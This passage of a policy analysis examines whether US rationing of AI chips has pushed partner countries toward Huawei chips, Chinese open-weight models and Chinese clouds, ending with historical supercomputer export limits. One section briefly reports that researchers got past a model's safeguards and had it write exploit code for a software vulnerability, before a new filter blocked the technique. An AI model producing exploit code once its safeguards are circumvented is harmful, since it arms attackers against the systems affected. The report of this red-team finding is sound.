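The Framework's repeal was a poor test of the critics' claim that caps push countries towards China, because the caps had never limited anyone. The Council on Foreign Relations nevertheless wrote after the repeal that this hypothesis was about to be tested "in real time". Saudi Arabia is a better test because it has needed licences since 2023. Malaysia has needed them only since November 2026, so any switch to China there would probably not show up in orders yet.

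## Have partners bought Chinese AI chips?

Since 2025 Huawei has offered AI chips to buyers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Egypt, but no large sale outside China has become public. Malaysia has come closest, having considered Huawei for a national AI project in September 2026. Two months later, the United States began requiring licences for the American alternative.

Huawei's AI chips are called Ascend. The 910B is the oldest model it has offered abroad, and the 910C puts two similar processors in one package. The newer 950 family went on sale in China in March 2026.

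| Date | Potential buyer | Chinese chips | Outcome by early December 2026 | American chips for the same country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Skyvast, a cloud company in Malaysia | 8 reportedly running, 3,000 planned by 2026 | Official announcement retracted; Huawei denied any sale | No licence for local buyers until November 2026 |
| July 2025 | UAE | Low thousands of 910Bs | No interest | 35,000 approved for G42 in November 2025, no limit since July 2026 |
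| July 2025 | Saudi Arabia | Low thousands of 910Bs | No deal announced | 35,000 approved for Humain |
| July 2025 | Thailand | Low thousands of 910Bs | No deal announced | No licence for local buyers until November 2026 |
| August 2026 | Egyptian government | 2,008, mostly from the 950 family | No sale announced | A 200-megawatt Nvidia data centre, number of chips not announced |
| September 2026 | Malaysian government | 910Cs, quantity unknown | No decision announced | Licence needed since 19 November 2026 |
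| November 2026 | Overseas cloud customers | Rented time on 950 chips | On sale, no customers named | Varies |

### The Gulf and Thailand

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had approached potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand about its 910B chip (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). The two Gulf states had recently struck deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips.

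Huawei's offers were tiny compared with the exports the US approved. A 910B performs about 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second and Nvidia's GB300 about 2,500 trillion, so 3,000 of the Chinese chips have the computing power of fewer than 400 GB300s. That is about 1% of the 35,000 that the US approved for each of G42 and Humain four months later.

Parties in the UAE showed no interest in Huawei's chips, The Jerusalem Post reported, and the state of the Thai talks was unclear. The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia* names Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, as one of the uninterested parties. G42, also in Abu Dhabi, had already removed its Huawei equipment to satisfy Washington, so MBZUAI had good reason to refuse a few thousand old chips even if it liked them.

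Huawei also offered these customers remote access to CloudMatrix 384, a system in China that links 384 of the better 910C chips. Huawei did not have enough 910Cs to export, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B* (2025). The Gulf's response is therefore weak evidence of how buyers would treat a large offer of Huawei's best hardware.

### Malaysia's vanishing announcement

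On 19 May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said her country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend servers "at national scale". She promised 3,000 units by 2026. The government distanced itself from the speech the next day (Free Malaysia Today, *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power*, 2025).

Teo's office retracted the remarks without explanation. The trade ministry then said the government was not involved in the project and that Malaysia was committed to export control laws, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt not involved in local AI project with Huawei, says ministry* (2025).

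The project existed in some form. Teo said at the launch that Skyvast ran its AI cloud on eight Ascend chips, and Developing Telecoms reports that Skyvast and Leadyo, a Chinese company, planned to install 3,000 GPUs. Other coverage described the 3,000 units as servers, which would make the plan eight times as large, since a typical AI server holds eight chips. Huawei told Fortune (2025) that it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the government had not bought any. Teo's and Huawei's statements could both be true if Leadyo or another intermediary supplied the eight chips.

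David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cited the speech as a justification for repealing the Diffusion Framework. The speech is weak support for the repeal, because the administration had announced the repeal six days before the speech, and the 3,000 planned chips would have fitted easily under Malaysia's cap of about 50,000 H100s. Skyvast may have worried about future supply, but nobody has shown that it tried to buy American chips and failed.

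Talks over roughly 3,000 chips were still unresolved that July, and no delivery has become public since.

### Malaysia considers Huawei again

In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards using Huawei chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project meant to give the country greater control over national data. The report, carried in Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), said a purchase would be a major victory for Chinese AI technology. The state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*.

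Malaysia's government was considering Huawei's 910C chip but had signed nothing. Stan (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before.

Nobody has said how many chips Malaysia would buy, but the budget sets an upper limit. A CloudMatrix 384 reportedly cost about $8 million in 2025. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on these systems, it could buy about 60, containing about 23,000 chips in total, more than ten times as many as in Huawei's offer to Egypt.

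The timing fits poorly with the claim that rationing drives countries to China, because a Malaysian-owned company could still buy Nvidia's chips without a licence in September. Bloomberg had reported in July 2025 that Washington was drafting limits on Malaysia and Thailand, so the Malaysian government may have expected restrictions. But it also wanted to keep sensitive data at home, and *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who said the government saw the choice as purely commercial.

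The American licence requirement of 19 November gave Malaysia new reasons both to buy from Huawei and to avoid provoking BIS. The trade minister promised to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington explained what it wanted, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). By early December the government had not announced a supplier for the national project.

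### Egypt gets two offers

Huawei's most detailed public offer went to Egypt. The company proposed to export 1,408 of its 950-series chips for training AI models, plus 600 chips for running them, which could be either 950-series chips or the older 910B, and to finish the work in 12 months. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, estimates that the whole offer would match the training capability of a few hundred top Nvidia chips. She also writes that Huawei had not completed any confirmed exports of Ascend chips by then.

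The US State Department responded by trying to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. President Xi Jinping visited Cairo on 1 September and agreed with President Abdel Fattah al-Sissi to expand cooperation on AI. Soon afterwards, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre that will use Nvidia technology (Lee, 2026, *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*).

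At roughly $65,000 a chip, $1 billion would buy about 15,000 GB300s. A 200-megawatt site could hold about 70,000 of them, so the announced sum may cover only the building or an early phase. Either way, the American project is far larger than Huawei's. It does not rule out a small Huawei system, and Egypt has not publicly rejected Huawei's bid.

Egypt is in Country Group D:4 and has needed American licences for AI chips since 2023, so its situation is closer than Poland's or India's to the one the critics describe. Its experience suggests that a Chinese offer can help a country bargain, since Washington began organising a better one within weeks. There is no public sign that Egypt first asked for American chips and was refused.

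### Offers without a named buyer

Huawei is also studying whether to use Ascend chips in its Latin American cloud. Mark Chen, who runs that business, gave no timeline and said the 950 family was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China. Patrick (2026) interviewed him in Rio de Janeiro for *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*, five months before the US put Brazil on its licence list.

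On 30 November 2026, Huawei began renting out its Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The company has not named any customers, said how much capacity it has set aside for them, or said where the chips are. If they are in China, a foreign company can use them without Huawei exporting anything, much as Chinese companies have used Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

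### How do the chips compare?

The table compares the 910C system with Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which links 72 chips of the kind Washington approved for G42 and Humain. The 910C is the chip Malaysia was considering. The 950 family is newer, but Huawei was still making it in limited quantities in September. The figures are published specifications, except for power, which analysts estimated.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB300 NVL72 |
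|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300,000 trillion | 180,000 trillion |
| Fast memory | 49 terabytes | 20 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 terabytes per second | 576 terabytes per second |
| Power | about 560 kilowatts | about 140 kilowatts |

Huawei's system is faster overall and has more memory than Nvidia's, but it needs more than five times as many chips. Each 910C does about 31% as much 16-bit work as a GB300, and the whole system uses about 2.4 times as much electricity for the same work. The extra electricity may not matter much to a Gulf state with cheap power, but the extra chips matter more to Huawei, which has to manufacture them.

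The gap is wider for 4-bit numbers, which many companies now use to run finished models cheaply. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, roughly estimates that the 910C has one-seventh of the 4-bit speed of the B300, the GPU inside the GB300. Hart also estimates that the 910C delivers 60–70% of an H100's performance when running language models. Its rated 16-bit speed is nearly 80% of the H100's, so some of its computing power probably goes unused in practice.

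Software is one likely reason. Developers have written code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, since 2007. Huawei has its own tools, called CANN, so a team that switches has to adapt and retest its code. Even leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still largely train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones to run them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). A ministry that only wants to run a finished open-weight model would therefore have less trouble with Huawei's chips than a company that wants to train a new one.

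Huawei argues that it can compensate for weaker chips by linking more of them. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, agrees that the "effective gap is narrowing" for this reason. Huawei also says its new cloud service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes, which outside customers will now be able to check.

If "a few hundred" Nvidia chips means 300 to 500, each of the 2,008 chips offered to Egypt would do 15–25% of the work of an Nvidia chip, well below the 40% in the choice model.

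### How many can China make?

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output for 2025 differ by up to a factor of nine. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and deliver most or all of them in China. He did not publish a method, and BIS had an interest in showing that its controls worked. Other estimates in think-tank papers were 400,000 and 1.8 million.

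Outsiders usually estimate production from the number of silicon wafers a factory can process, the number of processors that fit on each wafer and the share that work. About 80 processors of the 910B's size fit on a standard wafer, and each 910C needs two. If 40% work, a wafer yields 32 processors, enough for 16 finished chips. If 60% work, it yields enough for 24. A modest disagreement about yield therefore changes the estimate by half, and counting processors instead of finished chips doubles it.

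Bloomberg reported in September 2025, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans, that the company aimed to make about 600,000 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. Huawei may not meet that target, as it has struggled with production before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that redesigning the 910B for Chinese factories took at least two years, and that poor yields or limited capacity probably explain why the chip had fewer processing cores than its predecessor.

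Memory is another limit. Export controls have cut Huawei off from the latest AI memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, so it has designed its own for the 950 family of chips. Huawei cannot finish a chip without enough memory, even if the processor works.

The 2026 evidence on supply is indirect, but all of it suggests a shortage. The Straits Times reports that Huawei could not satisfy Chinese demand and had raised the price of its 950DT by 60%, blaming tight supplies of components. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, about 80 times as many as Huawei offered Egypt.

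Chinese demand is also moving away from Nvidia. In June, ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported that Huawei and other local companies had overtaken Nvidia in China. In early December, Free Malaysia Today (2026) carried a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were shifting part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. The three companies had been renting Nvidia chips abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, and the November rule threatened this arrangement.

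When Washington makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, it increases their demand for Huawei's chips, which leaves Huawei fewer to sell to Malaysia. Washington's approvals of H200 sales to China work in the opposite direction, because each Nvidia chip a Chinese company gets could free some Chinese chips for export.

As of August 2026, no foreign sales of Chinese AI chips had been confirmed. A small private sale could have escaped notice, as the eight chips in Malaysia nearly did, but a sale of tens of thousands of chips would be hard to hide.

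### Is it legal to use them?

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Framework, BIS warned companies worldwide against using advanced Chinese AI chips. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) sets out the legal argument in several steps.

The foreign direct product rule very probably covers these chips, because Chinese companies rely on American software to design them or American technology to make them. The designer would have needed a US licence to send the design to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send the chips back. Unless BIS granted those licences, someone probably broke US law before the chips went on sale.

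General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from buying, selling, using, financing or servicing an item if they know such a violation has occurred. By publishing its suspicion, BIS made it much harder for buyers to claim they did not know. Penalties include fines, prison and loss of export privileges.

BIS names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, but says the list is not exhaustive. The presumption covers any Chinese chip above the US performance threshold, which should include the 950 family. A buyer can ask its supplier to confirm that the right licences exist. The only exemption is for people who obtain a chip solely to analyse or test it. Law firm Crowell & Moring reads the warning as applying to both American and foreign companies.

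BIS first said in a press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but almost immediately revised the release to warn only of the risks. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) likewise describes a finding that violations are likely. China's commerce ministry then said that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law. The US warning was still in place when Malaysia considered Huawei in September 2026.

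The United States does not appear to have punished any foreign buyer under the guidance, but the threat alone may deter them. A telecoms company that uses Ascend chips usually also relies on American chips, software or bank loans. Malaysia's national AI project is worth about 0.5% of the nearly $100 billion its data centres have attracted. If buying from Huawei raised the chance of losing that investment by half a percentage point, the expected loss would equal the project's whole budget. This exaggerates the danger, because Washington would be more likely to punish one company than an entire industry. Still, a cautious finance ministry might do the same calculation and buy Nvidia, however well the Chinese chips performed.

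The deterrent became stronger in November 2026, at least for Malaysian-owned companies. BIS can now refuse them licences for American chips without having to prove they broke any law.

### Why are sales so low?

Huawei's low chip sales abroad could be due to a lack of spare supply, buyers' fear of American penalties, or a lack of demand. In the Gulf in 2025, all three probably applied. Low sales show that no partner has replaced Nvidia with Huawei, but not whether partners would keep choosing Nvidia if China had plenty of good chips and Washington made no threats.

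How long Washington can ration chips without losing customers depends partly on why sales of Chinese chips are low. A shortage could end within a few years as Chinese factories expand. Legal risk would last as long as buyers depended on American technology. A preference for Nvidia might remain even after the shortage and the legal risk had ended.

Egypt is the best test so far because Huawei offered it a specific number of chips and gave a date. Egypt then announced a much larger project with Nvidia, which suggests that it preferred American chips when it could get them. But Washington had hurried to make an offer, so the case does not show what Egypt would have done without that offer.

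Huawei's new overseas cloud service could provide better evidence, because companies can try it more easily than they can buy chips. If foreign companies stay away even when Huawei has spare capacity, a shortage cannot be the reason. Fear of penalties might be, because the guidance forbids using the chips as well as buying them. Comparing customers would help to test this. A company with no American chips to lose has less to fear from BIS, so if it also chose Nvidia, the reason would probably be that Nvidia's chips are better.

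The most useful comparison for judging the effect of rationing itself is between data centres within Malaysia. Since 19 November, Malaysian-owned data centres have needed licences that their American-owned competitors do not need. If BIS refuses some of these licences and the applicants then order Ascend chips for the same buildings, while the American-owned centres keep buying Nvidia's, critics will have the clear example they have lacked since January 2025 of rationing leading buyers to choose Chinese chips.

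## Have partners adopted Chinese models and cloud services?

Partners have adopted Chinese AI models much more readily than Chinese chips. The UAE and Saudi Arabia have built prominent models on Chinese ones, and Indian companies are evaluating others. But developers in Japan and the United States, which never faced the chip limits, have adopted Chinese models too.

### Why are models easier to adopt than chips?

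Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, have published the weights of many of their best models. Anyone can download them without an American export licence and run them on Nvidia's chips.

Running one of these models does not take many chips either. Saudi Arabia's newest Arabic model has 428 billion parameters, which take up about 428 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

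428 ÷ 80 ≈ 5.4

Six H100s could hold the model, so an ordinary eight-chip server could run it for a small number of users. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would fit on 18 H100s at half a byte per parameter. The Diffusion Framework would have let a small buyer import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Serving millions of people takes far more chips, but a ministry could have run its own copy of a very large Chinese model under the caps.

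A chip shortage alone is therefore a poor reason to choose a Chinese model. It might even favour American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run their models in their own or rented data centres and sell access over the internet. A restriction on those services would be a better reason to download a Chinese model.

A government that runs Qwen on its own servers depends on China less than one that rents computing power from Alibaba. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a provider can monitor and withdraw a hosted model but cannot recall weights that people have already copied. The government running Qwen would still need Alibaba for the next version, and Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Beijing could restrict future releases.

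### Chinese models in the Gulf

G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, built the reasoning model K2 Think on the Chinese model Qwen and ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. By the time they released it in September 2025, G42 had already removed its Huawei equipment. The UAE was still using Chinese software after accepting Washington's terms on hardware.

These choices are compatible. US officials worried that Huawei would gain access to American chips, and storing a model's weights on an isolated Emirati server does not give it that access. The model might still contain hidden flaws or political bias, which are separate risks.

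The UAE has relied on more than Qwen. MBZUAI based the second version of K2 Think, released in January 2026, on a model it had trained itself. Another Abu Dhabi institute released Falcon Arabic in May 2025. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that the UAE has also invested in Mistral, France's leading AI developer, and describes this mixture as a way to gain options, though not technological independence.

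Saudi Arabia has gone further with Chinese developers. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the state oil company, Aramco, had installed DeepSeek in its main data centre. On 3 September 2026, Humain announced humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from MiniMax. According to GDN Online, MiniMax made it by further training its own M3 model on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text. Humain says the model had the highest average score on seven public Arabic benchmarks among the leading models it tested.

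Humain offers the model as a research preview on its own platform. It plans to publish the weights after more safety work and fine-tuning, according to MENA Startup Digest's *HUMAIN Launches 428B-Parameter Arabic AI Model With Minimax*.

Arab News' *Saudi-owned Arabic app HUMAIN Chat launches in Kingdom* (2025) reports that developers in Saudi Arabia built Humain's previous Arabic model, ALLaM 34B. Humain paid a Chinese company, MiniMax, to develop the larger one. This is a closer relationship than downloading Qwen, because MiniMax did the work itself. If its engineers used American chips in Saudi Arabia, Humain would have given a Chinese company the kind of remote access that G42's earlier licence restricted.

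Liu (2026), in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model*, quotes a Chinese technology analyst who saw the deal as a new stage for China's AI exports. He said Chinese companies had mostly sold finished products abroad, whereas MiniMax was supplying the foundation for another country's model. Liu's newspaper, the Global Times, is Chinese state media and has reason to celebrate the deal, but the analyst's description is fair.

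Humain is hedging rather than switching to Chinese technology. Its data centres use American chips, and Mistral has announced a collaboration with it, worth hundreds of millions of euros, on cybersecurity, voice and models that perform well in Arabic. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) likewise describes the kingdom as deepening its ties with China while pursuing American partnerships.

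### India, Israel and Poland

There is less evidence of government adoption in the other three countries. India's electronics minister promised in January 2025 to host a DeepSeek model on Indian servers. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Indian companies were increasingly evaluating Qwen and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Gupta doesn't say how many companies, and a company can evaluate a model without coming to rely on it.

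No Polish or Israeli ministry appears to have publicly adopted a Chinese model, but some developers in both countries have built their own models on Chinese ones. The Polish project Bielik based its 11-billion-parameter model on one from Mistral and some smaller versions on Qwen, a Chinese model. Dicta, an Israeli research centre, adapted its largest third-generation Hebrew model from a Mistral model and its smallest from Qwen. These developers seem to have picked a suitable base for each size, so their use of Qwen is unlikely to be a protest against American chip policy.

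### Chinese clouds

The main Chinese cloud companies were operating in the Gulf before the United States restricted chip sales there. Alibaba opened a data centre in Dubai in 2016 and launched a service in Riyadh with Saudi partners in 2022. Huawei opened its Riyadh cloud region in September 2023, the month before BIS published its licence requirement for the Gulf. The restrictions cannot explain those openings, although they may have helped the companies win customers later.

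PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Trump’s AI thaw* similarly argues that the 2023 controls delayed flagship Gulf projects and that Chinese companies "swooped in" with AI platforms that had few restrictions on their use. This is evidence of what Chinese companies offered, but the article does not identify a Gulf customer that switched from an American platform to a Chinese one.

Huawei and Alibaba Cloud still had a presence in the UAE in May 2025, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. The Emirati government also uses Tencent for its services platform, so G42's break with Chinese suppliers did not extend to the whole state. In India, by contrast, Alibaba closed its Mumbai cloud region in 2024, six months before the Diffusion Framework.

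### How widely do people use Chinese models?

OpenRouter is a service that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of OpenRouter's traffic, measured in tokens, in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

That is a large increase, but 61% is not China's share of the world market. The figure leaves out less popular models and everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. People who use a routing service are also probably more willing than most to switch to a cheaper model. Token prices vary widely between models, so 61% of tokens could be less than half of spending. On the other hand, OpenRouter's data excludes models that companies run on their own servers, and the ability to do that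 is one of the main reasons to use open weights.

The figure also isn't broken down by country, so it doesn't show whether Saudi or Indian developers use Chinese models more than French developers do. Still, the timing weakens the claim that chip rationing caused the increase. Most countries' access to American chips barely changed over that period because the Framework's caps never took effect.

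In January 2026, Microsoft published market share estimates by country, though only for DeepSeek. The estimates were 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, with much lower use in North America and Europe. OpenAI does not offer its services in those four countries. This suggests that people turn to Chinese models when they cannot get American ones, but none of the four is a US partner, and all face much more severe restrictions than a limit on chips.

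### Does rationing explain the adoption?

The examples below suggest that countries facing no chip limits are also interested in Chinese models, so the limits may not be the main reason for using them.

| Country | Chip limits on local buyers at the time | Example of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Licence required | K2 Think, first version, built on Qwen |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence required | DeepSeek at Aramco; humain-m3, built on MiniMax-M3 |
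| Singapore | No general licence requirement | National model built on Qwen |
| Brazil | No general licence requirement | Rio de Janeiro's city model, built on Qwen |
| Japan | None; Tier 1 under the Framework | Japanese model from the company ABEJA, built on Qwen |
| United States | None | Airbnb's customer-service system, which uses Qwen |

Singapore and Brazil adopted Qwen before the US began requiring licences for their chips in November 2026. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, praised Qwen in October 2025 as good, fast and cheap. The market for Chinese AI that CEPA describes also includes American customers, though CEPA blames a US restriction for encouraging other customers to look abroad.

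Price, openness and quality can explain most of the cases without any effect from US chip limits, but a handful of examples cannot rule out a smaller effect. The Gulf states might be adopting Chinese models faster than they would have with unlimited access to chips, and nobody has measured whether they are.

#### Price

Jaspreet Bindra, who co-founded the Indian firm AI&Beyond, told Gupta that GLM-5.2 and Qwen could be significantly cheaper to run on domestic hardware and would eliminate recurring fees to an American provider. Companies must pay for that hardware, so the saving depends on how much they use it. Many tasks also do not need the best model. According to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), European users often choose cheaper Chinese models because they are good enough.

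#### Openness and language

A national AI company needs a model's weights to adapt it thoroughly. Even with unlimited Nvidia chips, Humain could not have commissioned another company to train Anthropic's best model on a trillion Arabic tokens, because Anthropic does not release the weights.

Developers of Hebrew and Polish models also start with whatever open model is the right size, then train it further on text in their own language. The finished model's quality in Arabic or Polish may depend as much on that later training as on the Chinese base. Humain ran the published comparison of its own model, so an independent test would be stronger evidence that MiniMax was the best choice.

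#### Quality

Chinese open-weight models are now close enough to the best American ones for many buyers to consider them. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap between the two countries' best models at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12–14 months. In June 2026, AI Frontiers likewise described open models as only months behind.

American companies such as Meta pioneered open-weight models, but Chinese companies now lead in them, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A government that needs open weights therefore has good reason to look at Chinese models first. Better American open-weight models might do more to win back developers like Humain than a larger chip allocation.

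The gap can be wider for particular tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3 that included 41 tasks in exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest closed models averaged about 20. A cybersecurity agency would notice that difference, but a company writing customer emails probably would not.

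### The June 2026 shutdown

In June 2026 the US government restricted American AI models directly. This gave foreign users a better reason to consider alternatives than the chip caps had.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

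Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order in the form of an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

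The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were right, foreigners could already get the disputed capability from a Chinese company.

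The government relaxed the order in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Selected US organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned worldwide; Mythos 5 remained limited to a set of US organisations |

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also agreed to cooperate with the government on future models and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions.

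#### How allies reacted

Much of the loudest criticism came from countries that had been in Tier 1 for chips. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the order showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of relying too much on particular models (Kim 2026, *Mythos Export Controls?*).

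*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects European reactions, including British MP Al Carns's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. However, Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so nobody could have depended on it for long. Users could also go back to Anthropic's older models or use OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AI Frontiers therefore expected little short-term economic damage in Europe.

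The Indian government was worried about future cut-offs. OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) summarises coverage of high-level talks on the risk to India's digital infrastructure and public services. S. Krishnan, the senior official at the electronics ministry, said afterwards that the Americans had promised not to cut off access once they had given it. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports that he also said India needed at least three or four reliable suppliers for a variety of technologies. Wanting several suppliers was sensible, since Lutnick's letter less than a week later left open the possibility of another cut-off.

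tbreak's *Anthropic Just Pulled Two AI Models Worldwide* reported that developers in the UAE also lost access, but the Gulf, Polish and Israeli governments appear to have said nothing publicly about the loss of access.

The episode worsened existing distrust. In the April 2026 essay *Suwerenne AI po polsku*, Konopczynski (2026) had already traced Europe's renewed interest in technological sovereignty to causes other than chips: the dispute over Greenland, American sanctions on members of the International Criminal Court, and threats to cut off Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network.

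#### Did governments buy anything different?

France made the clearest procurement announcements, and neither involved a Chinese supplier. On 16 June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said the country would adopt an AI model based on Mistral's technology. He also said its domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French company ChapsVision to replace Palantir, an American software firm. He linked the need for French tools to the events of the previous days. But an intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a new software supplier in four days, so the shutdown probably affected the announcement more than the choice.

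Other governments mostly tried to regain access to the American models. Chandler (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions. Bloomberg reported in *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) that Macron discussed access through "trusted partners" with other G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies. The EU's plans to fund its own capacity predated the shutdown.

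India's electronics ministry began testing critical code with other models that Krishnan considered 60–70% as capable as Mythos. He did not name them, so they may not have been Chinese. The ministry was still trying to get Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the Indian law firm Trilegal, wanted India to ask for the treatment given to allies, or at least for transparent rules. Poland had made much the same request about chips.

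More ambitious Indian ideas had not become policy. Mohandas Pai, a technology investor, called for a sovereign AI fund of about $5 billion a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* notes that the proposal had no legislation behind it. The article also says that Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to embrace open models, including Chinese ones, but the remarks it quotes are about India finding "her own way" and do not mention China.

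Chinese companies did try to benefit. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders, and Rio de Janeiro published its Qwen-based model a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser say this was no coincidence. The order may have influenced the timing and certainly helped the marketing, but developers cannot train a large model in a day or two. China was not the only possible beneficiary, since Sakana, a Japanese AI company, also promoted a model as free from export-control risk.

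Humain's MiniMax model came out less than three months after the shutdown, but there is no public evidence that the two are connected. The main advantage of MiniMax's model was that Humain could have it retrained and keep the weights, and the shutdown did not affect that.

The effects on private companies may take longer to appear. Gupta reports that businesses that leave an American model are unlikely to return quickly, because they would have to repeat performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. The same work discourages them from leaving, and Fable 5 was back within three weeks. A longer shutdown, or a second one, would give them more reason to switch.

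## What happened when earlier technologies were rationed?

The United States has also limited friendly countries' access to supercomputers, armed drones and communications satellites. India built its own supercomputers, Gulf states bought Chinese drones, and a French company designed satellites that it said had no American parts subject to export controls. Only the drone case looks much like the turn to China that critics of chip rationing predict.

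### Supercomputers

#### India's two Crays

In the mid-1980s India wanted to buy the XMP-24, a two-processor supercomputer from the American company Cray Research. Washington thought it too advanced to sell to a country with close ties to the Soviet Union. In October 1987 India settled for the single-processor XMP-14 in a $20 million deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister played down the difference, telling parliament that the smaller machine met India's needs and used the same kind of processor (Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987)).

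The US barred India from using the Cray computer for space and nuclear research, according to Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*. India's weather service, which ran the machine, reportedly also turned away engineers who wanted to use it to design combat aircraft and missiles.

A second sale fell through. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reported that Cray had built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. US officials then spent two years arguing over how to stop India from using it to design nuclear weapons, and India gave up on the purchase in December 1992. Cray could not find another buyer because the technology was by then 11 years old.

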